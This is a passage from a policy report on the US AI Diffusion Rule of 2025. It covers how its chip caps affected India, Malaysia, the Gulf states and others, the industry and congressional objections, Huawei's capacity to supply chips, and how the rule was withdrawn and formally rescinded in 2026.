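CSIS, using data from SemiAnalysis, put India's planned data centre capacity at about 3 gigawatts (GW) and ranked India as the country the rule would hurt most after Malaysia. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, had announced a 3 GW campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat that would use Nvidia's newest chips. Filling the campus with H100s would take about 2.1 million chips, or 43 times the rule's allocation for one country.

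The budget suggests a smaller site, at least at first. Reliance expected to invest $20 billion to $30 billion. At about $23,500 per H100, that would buy 850,000 to 1.3 million chips if none of it went on buildings or power. Even if Reliance spent only $10 billion on chips, it would have needed permission for about 425,000, more than eight times India's allocation. With national authorisation, Reliance could have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, enough for about 450 MW. Both limits would have been too low for an Indian company that wanted to own a site on this scale.

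American cloud companies were in a better position, and CSIS thought their large share of the Indian market would reduce the rule's impact. India could get more than 50,000 chips, contrary to common belief. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, explained the routes outside the allocation, but warned that the lack of any figure after 2027 might make it hard for Indian companies to plan.

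### A roadmap instead of a protest

Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Trump in Washington on 13 February. Their joint statement launched a technology partnership called TRUST and promised a plan to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure in India "by the end of the year", The Arunachal Times reported. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, summarise its aims as bringing more American-made AI infrastructure to India, removing obstacles to financing and powering it, and supporting new AI models. The cap worked against the first aim, but their summary does not list it among the obstacles.

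Officials from India and the United States discussed the rule with companies and outside experts at a meeting in India on 10 April. Chaudhuri and Mohanty of Carnegie India, the think tank that organised the meeting, report that participants considered the rule's purpose sound but generally agreed that Washington should revise it. An executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon reach its cap, which would cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The executive also worried about the 7 per cent limit on American cloud companies, although chips installed under that limit would not have counted against India's allocation.

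The meeting's main proposal was to set each country's cap by its population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. The case for population is the strongest, because an equal cap for every country allowed Malta roughly one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. Friendliness would have been no easier to measure than the criteria BIS had used, and the Polish or Israeli government would have claimed a very high score.

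India thus waited publicly while bargaining in private, as part of much wider talks on defence, trade and energy. It is impossible to tell how much this achieved, because the administration withdrew the rule for every country at once. In July, Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) noted that Indian companies could again buy all the chips they needed. It suggested that Vaishnaw's more recent talk of an Indian GPU by 2029 might be a response to American attempts to control the technology.

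### Malaysia, the most exposed

Malaysia had the most to lose of any capped country. CSIS expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW in 2027, which would make the country's capacity the third largest, after the United States and China. Developers had designed nearly half of the 3.5 GW for the most advanced Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that half could power about 25 times as many chips as Malaysia's allocation allowed.

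These buildings are expensive to use for anything else because they have liquid cooling and supply up to 130 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, which older chips do not need. Developers also borrow heavily and expect tenants to move in quickly, so a long wait for US approval could leave them repaying loans on empty buildings. CSIS thought many owners would therefore rent to American cloud companies with universal authorisation. But each of those companies had its 7 per cent limit, and other tenants might have moved to a Tier 1 country. Australia, with about 3 GW of planned capacity, looked likely to benefit most.

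Malaysia's dependence on Chinese customers made its case harder to argue. ByteDance was expected to lease data centre space there, and DayOne, a data centre company that was formerly part of China's GDS, was adding 415 MW by 2026, much of it also for ByteDance.

Malaysia's government reacted cautiously. Just before BIS published the rule, the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said such restrictions would "definitely impact Malaysia" and that ministries were discussing what to do, according to Bernama's *MOSTI, MITI Discuss Ways To Address Possible AI chip Export Restrictions* (2025). Three days later the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, reassured investors that existing data centres would be unaffected. He promised to wait and see, and to talk to the incoming US administration, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres*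 (2025). He was right about existing sites, because BIS did not count chips already delivered, but most of the planned capacity had not yet been built.

Malaysia then tried to show that it could control the chips. In February the trade ministry denied that the country was a transit point for smuggling them to China (The Star's *Malaysia committed to export controls, denies AI chip smuggling claims to China*, 2025). In March the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to "monitor every shipment" of Nvidia chips. He said he had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules for data centres (Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*).

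This was closer to BIS's stated criteria than anything Poland or Israel offered in public, but the cap was probably not the main reason for it. The US request concerned diversion, and Malaysia was already investigating servers that had arrived there in the Singapore fraud case. The ministry welcomed the US review of the rule in May, according to The Star's *Miti welcomes US move to review AI chip export rules* (2025). In July, after the cap had gone, it still imposed its own controls on exporting AI chips or moving them through the country, as the law firm Baker McKenzie describes in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

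### Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore was an early hub for data centres, but a shortage of electricity limited their growth before any American rule did. In 2019 it stopped approving new ones after forecasts that data centres would use 12 per cent of its electricity by 2030. It later allowed 80 MW for four new sites and in 2024 promised another 300 MW. That 300 MW could power four times the country allocation of AI chips if operators used all of it for them, so the cap could have limited how many they installed.

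Singapore's most visible step in early 2025 was to prosecute the alleged server fraud. In March prosecutors told a court that firms based in Singapore had fraudulently supplied American servers to Malaysia (Jaiswal (2025), in *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*). A commentator in The Diplomat thought that Singapore and Israel could probably enter the top group by aligning firmly with US policy on China. That would have been a major sacrifice for Singapore, which trades heavily with both countries.

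Indonesia had more land and renewable energy than Singapore. The operator BDx had finished the first phase of an AI campus at Jatiluhur that could grow to 500 MW, seven times the power that the chips in Indonesia's country allocation would use. Chinese companies were also interested in Indonesia, and Tencent had pledged $500 million towards a third data centre there by 2030.

The largest single proposal was in Brazil, where Scala Data Centers wanted to build a 4.75 GW "AI City" beside an idle 3 GW substation for more than $90 billion. CSIS took the plan seriously because few other places had so much power available, but Scala still needed the money. The cap would have made lenders more cautious about an already uncertain project. Neither Indonesia nor Brazil appears to have publicly disputed the cap with Washington.

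### Why some Gulf and Central Asian buyers stood to gain

The 2023 controls covered most of the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, so a Saudi hospital that wanted 100 H100s had to wait for its supplier to apply for a licence and for US officials to decide. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the hospital could have bought them by signing a statement that it was within its annual allowance. For a hospital in India, Malaysia or Israel, which had needed no licence before, the same statement would have been an extra formality.

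The effects were more mixed for the large Gulf companies. The old system set no numerical limit, but approval could take months of negotiation, as G42 had found. The new one had published conditions but imposed a cap. G42 and its data centre company Khazna had 406 MW planned across 13 sites by 2027, within the roughly 450 MW that one company could fill under national authorisation. But their longer-term plans for the region totalled 5 GW. Saudi Arabia was planning a $5 billion AI centre of 1.5 GW, and Google was considering 3 GW of capacity near the King Salman Energy Park.

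The Saudi and Emirati governments felt that the rule discriminated against them despite their special relations with the United States, and they pressed the Trump administration to drop it, according to Globes. Both had unusual leverage as large investors in funds of the Japanese company SoftBank, a partner in the giant American data centre project that Trump had promoted in January. By 12 May, when Trump was about to visit the region, the UAE had reportedly been promised looser restrictions. Both countries later obtained chips through agreements with Washington.

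Small buyers had no such agreements. When the administration abandoned the rule but kept the 2023 controls, a hospital in Riyadh or a university in Central Asia could no longer expect to buy a few hundred chips without a licence.

### Who had most to lose, and who could bargain

BIS never enforced the cap, so the comparison has to rest on plans from early 2025, many of which were only announcements.

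| State | Licence needed before 2025? | Largest plans | Likely effect of the rule | How the government responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | State supercomputer with about 2,000 chips; a proposal for 19,200 H100-equivalents | Lower rank; scrutiny of defence purchases | Asked for a waiver; held talks on technology controls |
| India | No | About 3 GW; a further 3 GW proposed by Reliance | Limits on large sites owned by Indian companies | Negotiated within a wider partnership |
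| Malaysia | No | About 3.5 GW by 2027 | Empty or delayed data centres | Waited, then tightened its own controls |
| Singapore | No | 300 MW of new capacity | Possible limit on AI use of scarce power | Prosecuted alleged fraud |
| Indonesia | No | One campus of up to 500 MW | Slower growth | No prominent public dispute |
| Brazil | No | Proposal for 4.75 GW | Harder financing | No prominent public dispute |
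| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes | 406 MW for G42 and Khazna by 2027; several GW later | Easier small purchases; a ceiling on the largest projects | Pressed Trump's administration directly |

Israel's complaint was the most like Poland's. The cap left Israel room to grow, and the harm came mainly from being placed in a lower tier and having to justify military uses. Malaysia and India had the most investment at risk. American cloud companies partly protected India's investment because they could install chips outside the country's allocation. Many of Malaysia's customers were the Chinese companies that BIS wanted to keep away from advanced chips.

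A state's bargaining power did not depend on how much it needed chips or how close it was to the United States. The Gulf states could offer investment and sites with abundant energy, and they had Trump's attention. India could offer a huge market, and Malaysia better checks on shipments. Israel had military ties, valuable engineers and a prime minister with access to the White House, but it got no promise in February, and its officials were still waiting for serious talks in May.

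## What did industry say, and would capped countries have turned to China?

American companies argued that the rule would hurt the United States, because foreign customers who could not buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Chip makers, cloud companies and Republicans in Congress made versions of this argument, though they disagreed about which parts of the rule to keep.

### The companies that sell chips

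Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS issued it. In a statement on the company's blog, Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, accused the Biden administration of drafting the rule in secret and trying to "rig market outcomes". He also praised Trump, as Goldman noted in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (2025). Finkle complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers, which was mostly wrong because BIS had exempted most gaming cards.

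Nvidia had an obvious financial stake in the rule, since it sold most of the chips covered. But its sales might not have fallen much at first. Anthropic was complaining of a chip shortage in the United States at the time, so other customers would probably have bought the chips that capped countries could not.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), whose members earn 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, warned the same day that the rule risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". In April, SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) argued that a cap would encourage companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out rivals, and that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. If the large cloud companies got universal authorisation instead, SIA expected them to become a global oligopoly.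 Smaller cloud companies would have lost out either way, and chip makers would have had to sell to a few very powerful customers.

SIA also thought the low-volume exemption was already out of date. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. At that rate, an allowance that covered 1,700 chips would cover only about 425 two years later.

SIA also complained about how the rules treated half-finished chips. A day after the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a regulation that presumed most advanced silicon wafers were meant for data centres. A wafer can cross several borders between the factory and the packaging plant, and SIA feared that officials would count it against a cap each time. The manufacturing exception seems to have covered most of these shipments, although SIA pointed out that it did not cover repair and refurbishment.

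SIA wanted BIS to sort countries by the groups of trusted partners already in the export regulations, which would presumably have left Poland, India and Israel uncapped. It did not ask for an end to all controls.

### The cloud companies

Because the large American cloud companies could apply for universal authorisation, their objections depended on how well its conditions fitted their plans.

Oracle was the most hostile company. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, began writing about the rule from a draft, before BIS had issued it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) argued that AI chips work in large groups, so a Chinese supplier with weaker chips could match American performance by providing more of them. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game, because the same kind of chip had long powered computer games. He also recalled that Huawei had won much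 of Africa's telecoms business with cheap, subsidised equipment.

Glueck's post also lists the 20 partners in the draft rule, including Poland and Switzerland. The final rule kept only the other 18. In February he wrote that Oracle had missed the news of what the two countries had done to lose their places. If his list was accurate, US officials had been willing to trust both countries only weeks before the final rule, which makes a long-standing worry about their export controls a less likely reason for the caps.

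The United States and Tier 1 together had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity, so the caps affected less than a quarter of the market, and American companies could still sell a good deal there. Glueck's claim in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 per cent and hand it to the Chinese therefore does not hold up.

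A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) named Oracle among the companies that might get universal authorisation, but attacked the terms. He divided the 25 per cent limit for all of Tier 2 by the 7 per cent limit for one country, and concluded that about three and a half countries could get chips. But that is only the number of countries in which a company could reach the full 7 per cent, and the company could instead have put 1 per cent in each of 25 countries. His objection to FedRAMP High, the required security standard, was stronger. One of its controls requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction, so no ordinary foreign site could meet the standard. Read literally, this requirement would have made universal authorisation useless abroad, which BIS can hardly have intended.

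Oracle had particular reason to dislike the 7 per cent limit, because its planned investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded it. Microsoft had a larger share of its capacity in the United States and planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget there, so it was well placed to meet the requirement to keep half its computing power in the country.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep much of the rule. In a Microsoft post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he asked the administration to stop putting allies in a second tier and to end the quantitative caps, but he supported the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers could use them. Globes' *Microsoft* (2025) reported on the post on 27 February. Microsoft also wanted the Commerce Department to have more money for enforcement,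 according to Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. It complained about small data centre companies in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions about who was renting their chips. Those companies did pose a diversion risk, but they also competed with Microsoft and would have found the security standards much harder to meet than it would.

Smith called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He argued that customers in capped countries had begun to doubt whether they could buy enough computing power in the future, and that this doubt would make them look elsewhere. Customers can have such doubts long before their country reaches its cap. Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, for example. Even if all of that money had been spent on H100s, at about $23,500 each, it would have bought some 30,000 chips,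 fewer than Poland's country allocation alone.

Meyer reported that Google accepted the rule's security aims but told the White House that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, had joined four other trade groups in a letter of protest in December, before BIS published anything (CCIA, 2025).

### OpenAI and Congress

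In a submission to the White House on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers but changing which countries belonged in each. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of diversion would join Tier 1, which would have no caps on computing power. Tier 2 would contain only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier 3. Unlike the actual rule, the plan would give these countries a published route to Tier 1.

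The plan suited OpenAI, which sells its models around the world and needs enormous computing power to run them. OpenAI also wanted governments to coordinate bans on Huawei's chips, and to keep Chinese models that it considered a security risk out of Tier 1 data centres. The second measure would have hindered DeepSeek, a direct competitor. But business interests alone do not explain the companies' positions, because Anthropic sells similar products and supported the caps.

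In April, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2025) says Pete Ricketts of Nebraska led the group, which also included Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville. They warned that Tier 2 buyers would turn to "Communist China's unregulated, cheap substitutes", or that companies in Tier 2 countries would develop their own technology outside US export controls. They also called Israel's exclusion from Tier 1 inexplicable.

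Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 30 April. They compared the danger to the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks and added that foreign sales pay for developing the next generation of American chips (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025).

### How many chips could China have exported?

Glueck, Smith and the members of Congress gave no estimate of how many chips China could export. A data centre company in Kuala Lumpur could switch to Chinese chips only if a supplier had some to spare, they ran its customers' models well enough, and the company accepted the cost and legal risk. For companies to switch, Huawei only had to fill the gap left by the caps, not match Nvidia's output.

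Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Estimates of its production in 2025 varied widely:

| Estimate | Year | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder | 2024 | 507,000 |
| US officials, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 |
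| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

Part of the disagreement was about Huawei's stockpile of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC despite US controls. SemiAnalysis expected these to run out within nine months of September 2025, but thought that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would by then be able to make enough replacements. Some reports also counted dies instead of finished chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put Huawei's plans at up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies.

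Even the highest estimate left little for export. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations that argues for keeping US controls, cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. If all 805,000 chips had been 910Cs, their combined power would have been:

805,000 × 0.6 = 483,000 H100-equivalents

That is nearly ten country allocations, or fewer than three by the US government's estimate. Chinese companies wanted more than a million processors that year, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), so any exports would have worsened the shortage in China.

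Huawei had more chips to sell in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its 1.5 million chips were equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or about 18 country allocations. Nvidia's output for the year comes to 23 million H100-equivalents. Demand in capped countries is a better comparison. The Malaysian data centres that developers had designed for Nvidia's best chips could hold about 1.25 million H100s by 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output would have filled about 70 per cent of that capacity, leaving nothing for China or any other country.

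High-bandwidth memory now limits production more than the supply of dies does. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026. It expects another 750,000 to use a slower type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 to depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that Huawei could not meet demand and had raised the price of one of its newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 per cent. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of them, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production that year.

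The shortage also weakens the comparison with 5G. Huawei won telecoms customers by offering plenty of equipment at low prices, which it can't yet do with AI chips. Beijing could still export some chips, leaving fewer for Chinese buyers, and The Straits Times describes a state-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and McGuire warns that large imports would let Chinese companies build competitive data centres overseas for the first time.

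The critics have a stronger case in the longer term. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would still be far below Nvidia's output, but at least 240 times the allocation BIS set for one country. A cap frozen at the 2025 level would by then have given Huawei a large opportunity.

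### Would the chips have been good enough?

Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Huawei chip.

The difference can be smaller for running a finished model. The chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory while it generates an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. A hospital or bank that only wanted to run a model might therefore have found the Huawei chip acceptable.

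Training AI models on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software, to which customers who switch must adapt their own programs, years behind Nvidia's.

Glueck was right that a supplier can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. Huawei sells a system that links 384 chips and plans one with 8,192. But Huawei is short of chips, and this approach uses more of them for each customer.

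### The US warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and also tried to discourage companies from buying Huawei's chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on an existing ban on buying, using, financing or transporting an item covered by US export law while knowing that a violation of that law involving the item has occurred or is about to occur.

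BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their advanced chips with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology. Making the chips would then have required a US licence, which the companies probably did not have. A Malaysian data centre that used an Ascend chip could therefore be breaking US law even if no American took part in the sale. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". The penalties include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges, which could cut off a data centre company's access to Nvidia chips as well.

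The Commerce Department originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would break US export controls. It deleted those words within days, The Japan Times reported, but the guidance still applied outside the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the guidance as presuming a violation by both American and foreign users. China responded by threatening legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the US measures, according to Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*. A company in a third country could therefore face penalties from Washington for using the chips and from Beijing for refusing them on Washington's orders.

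### What Huawei offered, and who bought

Malaysia seemed about to ignore the warning a week later, when its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced on 19 May that a national AI project would run DeepSeek and other models on Huawei's Ascend chips. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, shared the news the next day as proof that the administration had been right to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. Teo's office then retracted the remarks about Huawei. The company told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had not bought any.

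Huawei was looking for foreign customers, though. In July 2025 Advisor Perspectives reported that Huawei had offered low thousands of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It had too few of the newer 910C to export, so it offered customers remote access to a system of 910Cs in China. None of these offers had produced a final deal. An Emirati university showed no interest, although one person described talks with the Saudi data authority as advanced.

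US officials drew opposite conclusions from the offers. Some wanted to approve American exports quickly, before Huawei could win customers and sell them more later. Others thought offers of only a few thousand old chips proved that Washington could take its time and insist on strict security conditions.

The administration had already abandoned the caps, so the lack of sales does not properly test the companies' prediction. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had just announced deals for more than a million American chips and had little reason to buy from Huawei. But judging by the size of its offers, Huawei could have replaced only a few thousand chips in each country if the caps had applied, while the largest projects needed hundreds of thousands. McGuire also found no evidence, as of December 2025, that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China. Capped buyers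 therefore could not have turned to China on any important scale in 2025. Most would have rented from American cloud companies, built less or waited.

By September 2026 the prospect was more realistic. Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Malaysia's would be the first government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and US officials were working on a rival offer.

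Malaysia was considering this when it faced no cap, and the project would also have fitted under the old one. At $20,000 each, the whole budget would buy about 24,700 chips, which would use just under half of the allocation even if each were as powerful as an H100. The government said it wanted greater control over national data, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia does not want merely to consume foreign technology. A US cap would have strengthened that motive, as Smith had argued, but the motive remained after the cap was removed.

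New US licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, came into force in November 2026. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In Malaysia's first response, a deputy trade minister told parliament that the government would comply and had directed data centres to follow the new rules, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If the pause lasts, it will be a better test of whether buyers switch to Chinese suppliers than anything in 2025. For now, the companies' claim that capped countries would turn to China fits a few government projects in 2026, but not the large commercial data centres that the caps would have restricted most.

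### Chinese models on American chips

A country can also come to rely on Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a company in Jakarta or Warsaw can download one and run it on Nvidia chips it already has. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and Huawei's problems producing chips do not affect the supply of copies.

Glueck emphasised this route more after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He predicted that customers without enough American technology would turn to Chinese cloud companies for models like DeepSeek's. OpenAI expected China to promote these models through the Belt and Road programme by pressuring countries that needed both AI and infrastructure funding.

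The AI Diffusion Rule could have encouraged the use of Chinese models in a limited way. A Polish bank could download DeepSeek's weights freely but would have struggled to get the weights of the most powerful closed American models. Few American developers would have shared those weights anyway, and the bank could still have used their models online or downloaded an American model with published weights.

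OpenAI warned that DeepSeek's users gave up their privacy, because Chinese law could force the company to hand over their data. This risk applies to users of DeepSeek's own online service. A bank that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, and DeepSeek cannot take the copy back. But the model could still have faults or political bias that the developer had trained into it, and the bank would depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

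In both 2025 and 2026, dependence on Chinese models was more plausible than a switch to Chinese chips, though it is unclear how many businesses in the capped countries have chosen those models. The caps would have had only a modest influence on that choice, because a free model also appeals to a company with plenty of American chips.

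## Why was the rule withdrawn, and when did it legally end?

The AI Diffusion Rule legally ended on 19 November 2026, although many accounts date its repeal to May 2025. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. But an agency must issue a new regulation to repeal an existing one, and BIS took another 18 months to publish it.

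The wording of the announcement added to the confusion. BIS issued two versions of its press release, which GAO later compared. In the PDF dated 12 May, the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, while on the web page of 13 May it had "announced" one. Further down the page, BIS (2025) said it still planned to publish "a regulation formalizing the rescission". The Minnesota newspaper Star Tribune reported in *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) that the department "has rescinded" the rule. Even *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a National Law Review article by export lawyers about the regulation that actually carried out the rescission, mistakenly dates it to 2025.

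### The official reasons

BIS argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. It also accepted the complaint made in Poland and Israel, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries.

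The week before, a Commerce Department spokeswoman had said that officials "didn't like the tiered system" and considered it "unenforceable", according to CTech's *Trump's AI chip policy shift poised to benefit Israel's tech sector* (2025).

The spokeswoman did not explain what made the rule unenforceable. BIS had sorted countries into groups before, and it kept enforcing the 2023 licence requirements, which also depend on a list of countries. Other parts of the rule would have been much harder to enforce. Officials would have had to trace the ultimate owners of thousands of small buyers, for example, and control model weights that foreign developers had trained abroad. The alternative she described, a worldwide licensing system based on agreements with individual governments, would probably have needed even more staff.

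### Allies, companies and the Gulf trip

The rule probably would not have been withdrawn without the change of president, since the officials who wrote it had offered Poland consultations but no change. The new presidency does not fully explain the withdrawal, however, because the Trump administration kept the rule for almost four months. In February a senior official ruled out exceptions on national security grounds, and Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first administration, had publicly supported the approach. CTech reported that officials were still debating the rule a week before the announcement.

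Industry's influence shows in the official reasons, which closely follow Nvidia's and Oracle's earlier arguments. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concludes that BIS "seems to have accepted" the critics' view that the restrictions were too broad and would weaken American companies. But the industry was divided. Anthropic wanted to keep the caps and Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards, and the administration dropped both.

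The influence of the allies' complaints is harder to judge. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) mentions considerable pushback from allies and AI companies, which shows that officials heard the complaints but not that they acted because of them. If relations with Poland and Israel had been the main concern, BIS could have moved the two countries to Tier 1. Both had asked for better treatment, but neither got it until BIS dropped the system for every country, including those that had hardly complained. The administration had also just announced tariffs on many of the same countries, so it was willing to strain these relationships for other purposes.

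Trump's trip to the Gulf began the same week. The large chip deals that followed would have been hard to reconcile with a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents per country, which may have strengthened the case for dropping the rule. But the timing makes sense without the trip, because companies would have had to start complying on 15 May. The Commerce Department had also confirmed the week before that it intended to drop the rule. The PDF file GAO cites has a name beginning with "05.07", so officials may have had a draft by 7 May. The withdrawal did not open the Gulf market by itself, since the 2023 controls still required a licence for chips going there.

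No official statement ranks these causes. The capped countries supplied one of the reasons the administration gave publicly, and they were freed from the caps. Nobody can show that the rule would have survived without their complaints, or that those complaints would have achieved anything without the companies' help.

### The options in May 2025

The administration had not decided what would replace the rule. Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) examined four possible policies: a revised tier system, an American monopoly, repeal without a replacement, and separate deals with each country.

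The analysis favoured keeping the tiers but changing which countries were in each. Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire EU could join the top group, because they posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets for American cloud companies. India would stay in the middle group with a larger allocation, which it could increase through an agreement with Washington. Trusted American cloud companies would still have to build most of their capacity at home, but would no longer face the 7 per cent limit for each capped country.

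Small buyers would have faced a stricter limit. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the low-volume exemption from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to about 300, and then doubling the figure annually for three years. Over the first three years a buyer could have received:

300 + 600 + 1,200 = 2,100 H100-equivalents

The AI Diffusion Rule allowed about 5,100 chips over the same period. The lower limit would still have covered most hospitals and universities, and a smuggler would have needed many more shell companies to collect a large number of chips.

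The analysis also recommended telling countries that they could move up a tier, but not exactly which reforms would qualify them. That would have preserved American bargaining power, but it would not have satisfied the Polish and Swiss officials who had spent months asking what their countries had done wrong.

The second option, an American monopoly, meant restricting chip exports even to close allies. The Carnegie Endowment expected this to slow American AI development, because US companies needed the electricity available in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. Washington could also have lost the help of Japan and the Netherlands, whose restrictions on chipmaking equipment held back Chinese manufacturers.

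The third option was to repeal the rule without replacing it, either by returning to the 2023 controls or by abolishing all limits outside the arms-embargoed countries. The analysis called the milder version "far from the worst outcome" in the short term, but predicted that smuggling would keep moving to new regions. Smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia, and new controls in Southeast Asia might push it towards India or Latin America.

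Separate deals with each government would have let Washington ask for more than chip security. It could have pressed India, for example, to lower its trade barriers and buy less Russian oil. But this approach required many negotiations, and the State and Commerce Departments had few people to conduct them. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange the deal between Microsoft and G42. The Carnegie Endowment warned that officials might give away valuable technology for minor trade concessions, or fall so far behind that they stopped exports by accident.

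The administration combined the milder form of repeal with a few separate deals. Most countries went back to the 2023 controls, while the Gulf governments negotiated for large numbers of chips. Countries like Poland no longer needed anything from Washington, so the United States avoided the backlog but gave up most of its bargaining power over them.

### Unenforced but still in the regulations

Exporters therefore faced regulations that conflicted with the agency's instructions. If an American supplier wanted to ship 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025, the regulations still required a licence, but Kessler had told enforcement officials to ignore that requirement. Older controls still applied to a shipment to Saudi Arabia, because the announcement left them in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains.

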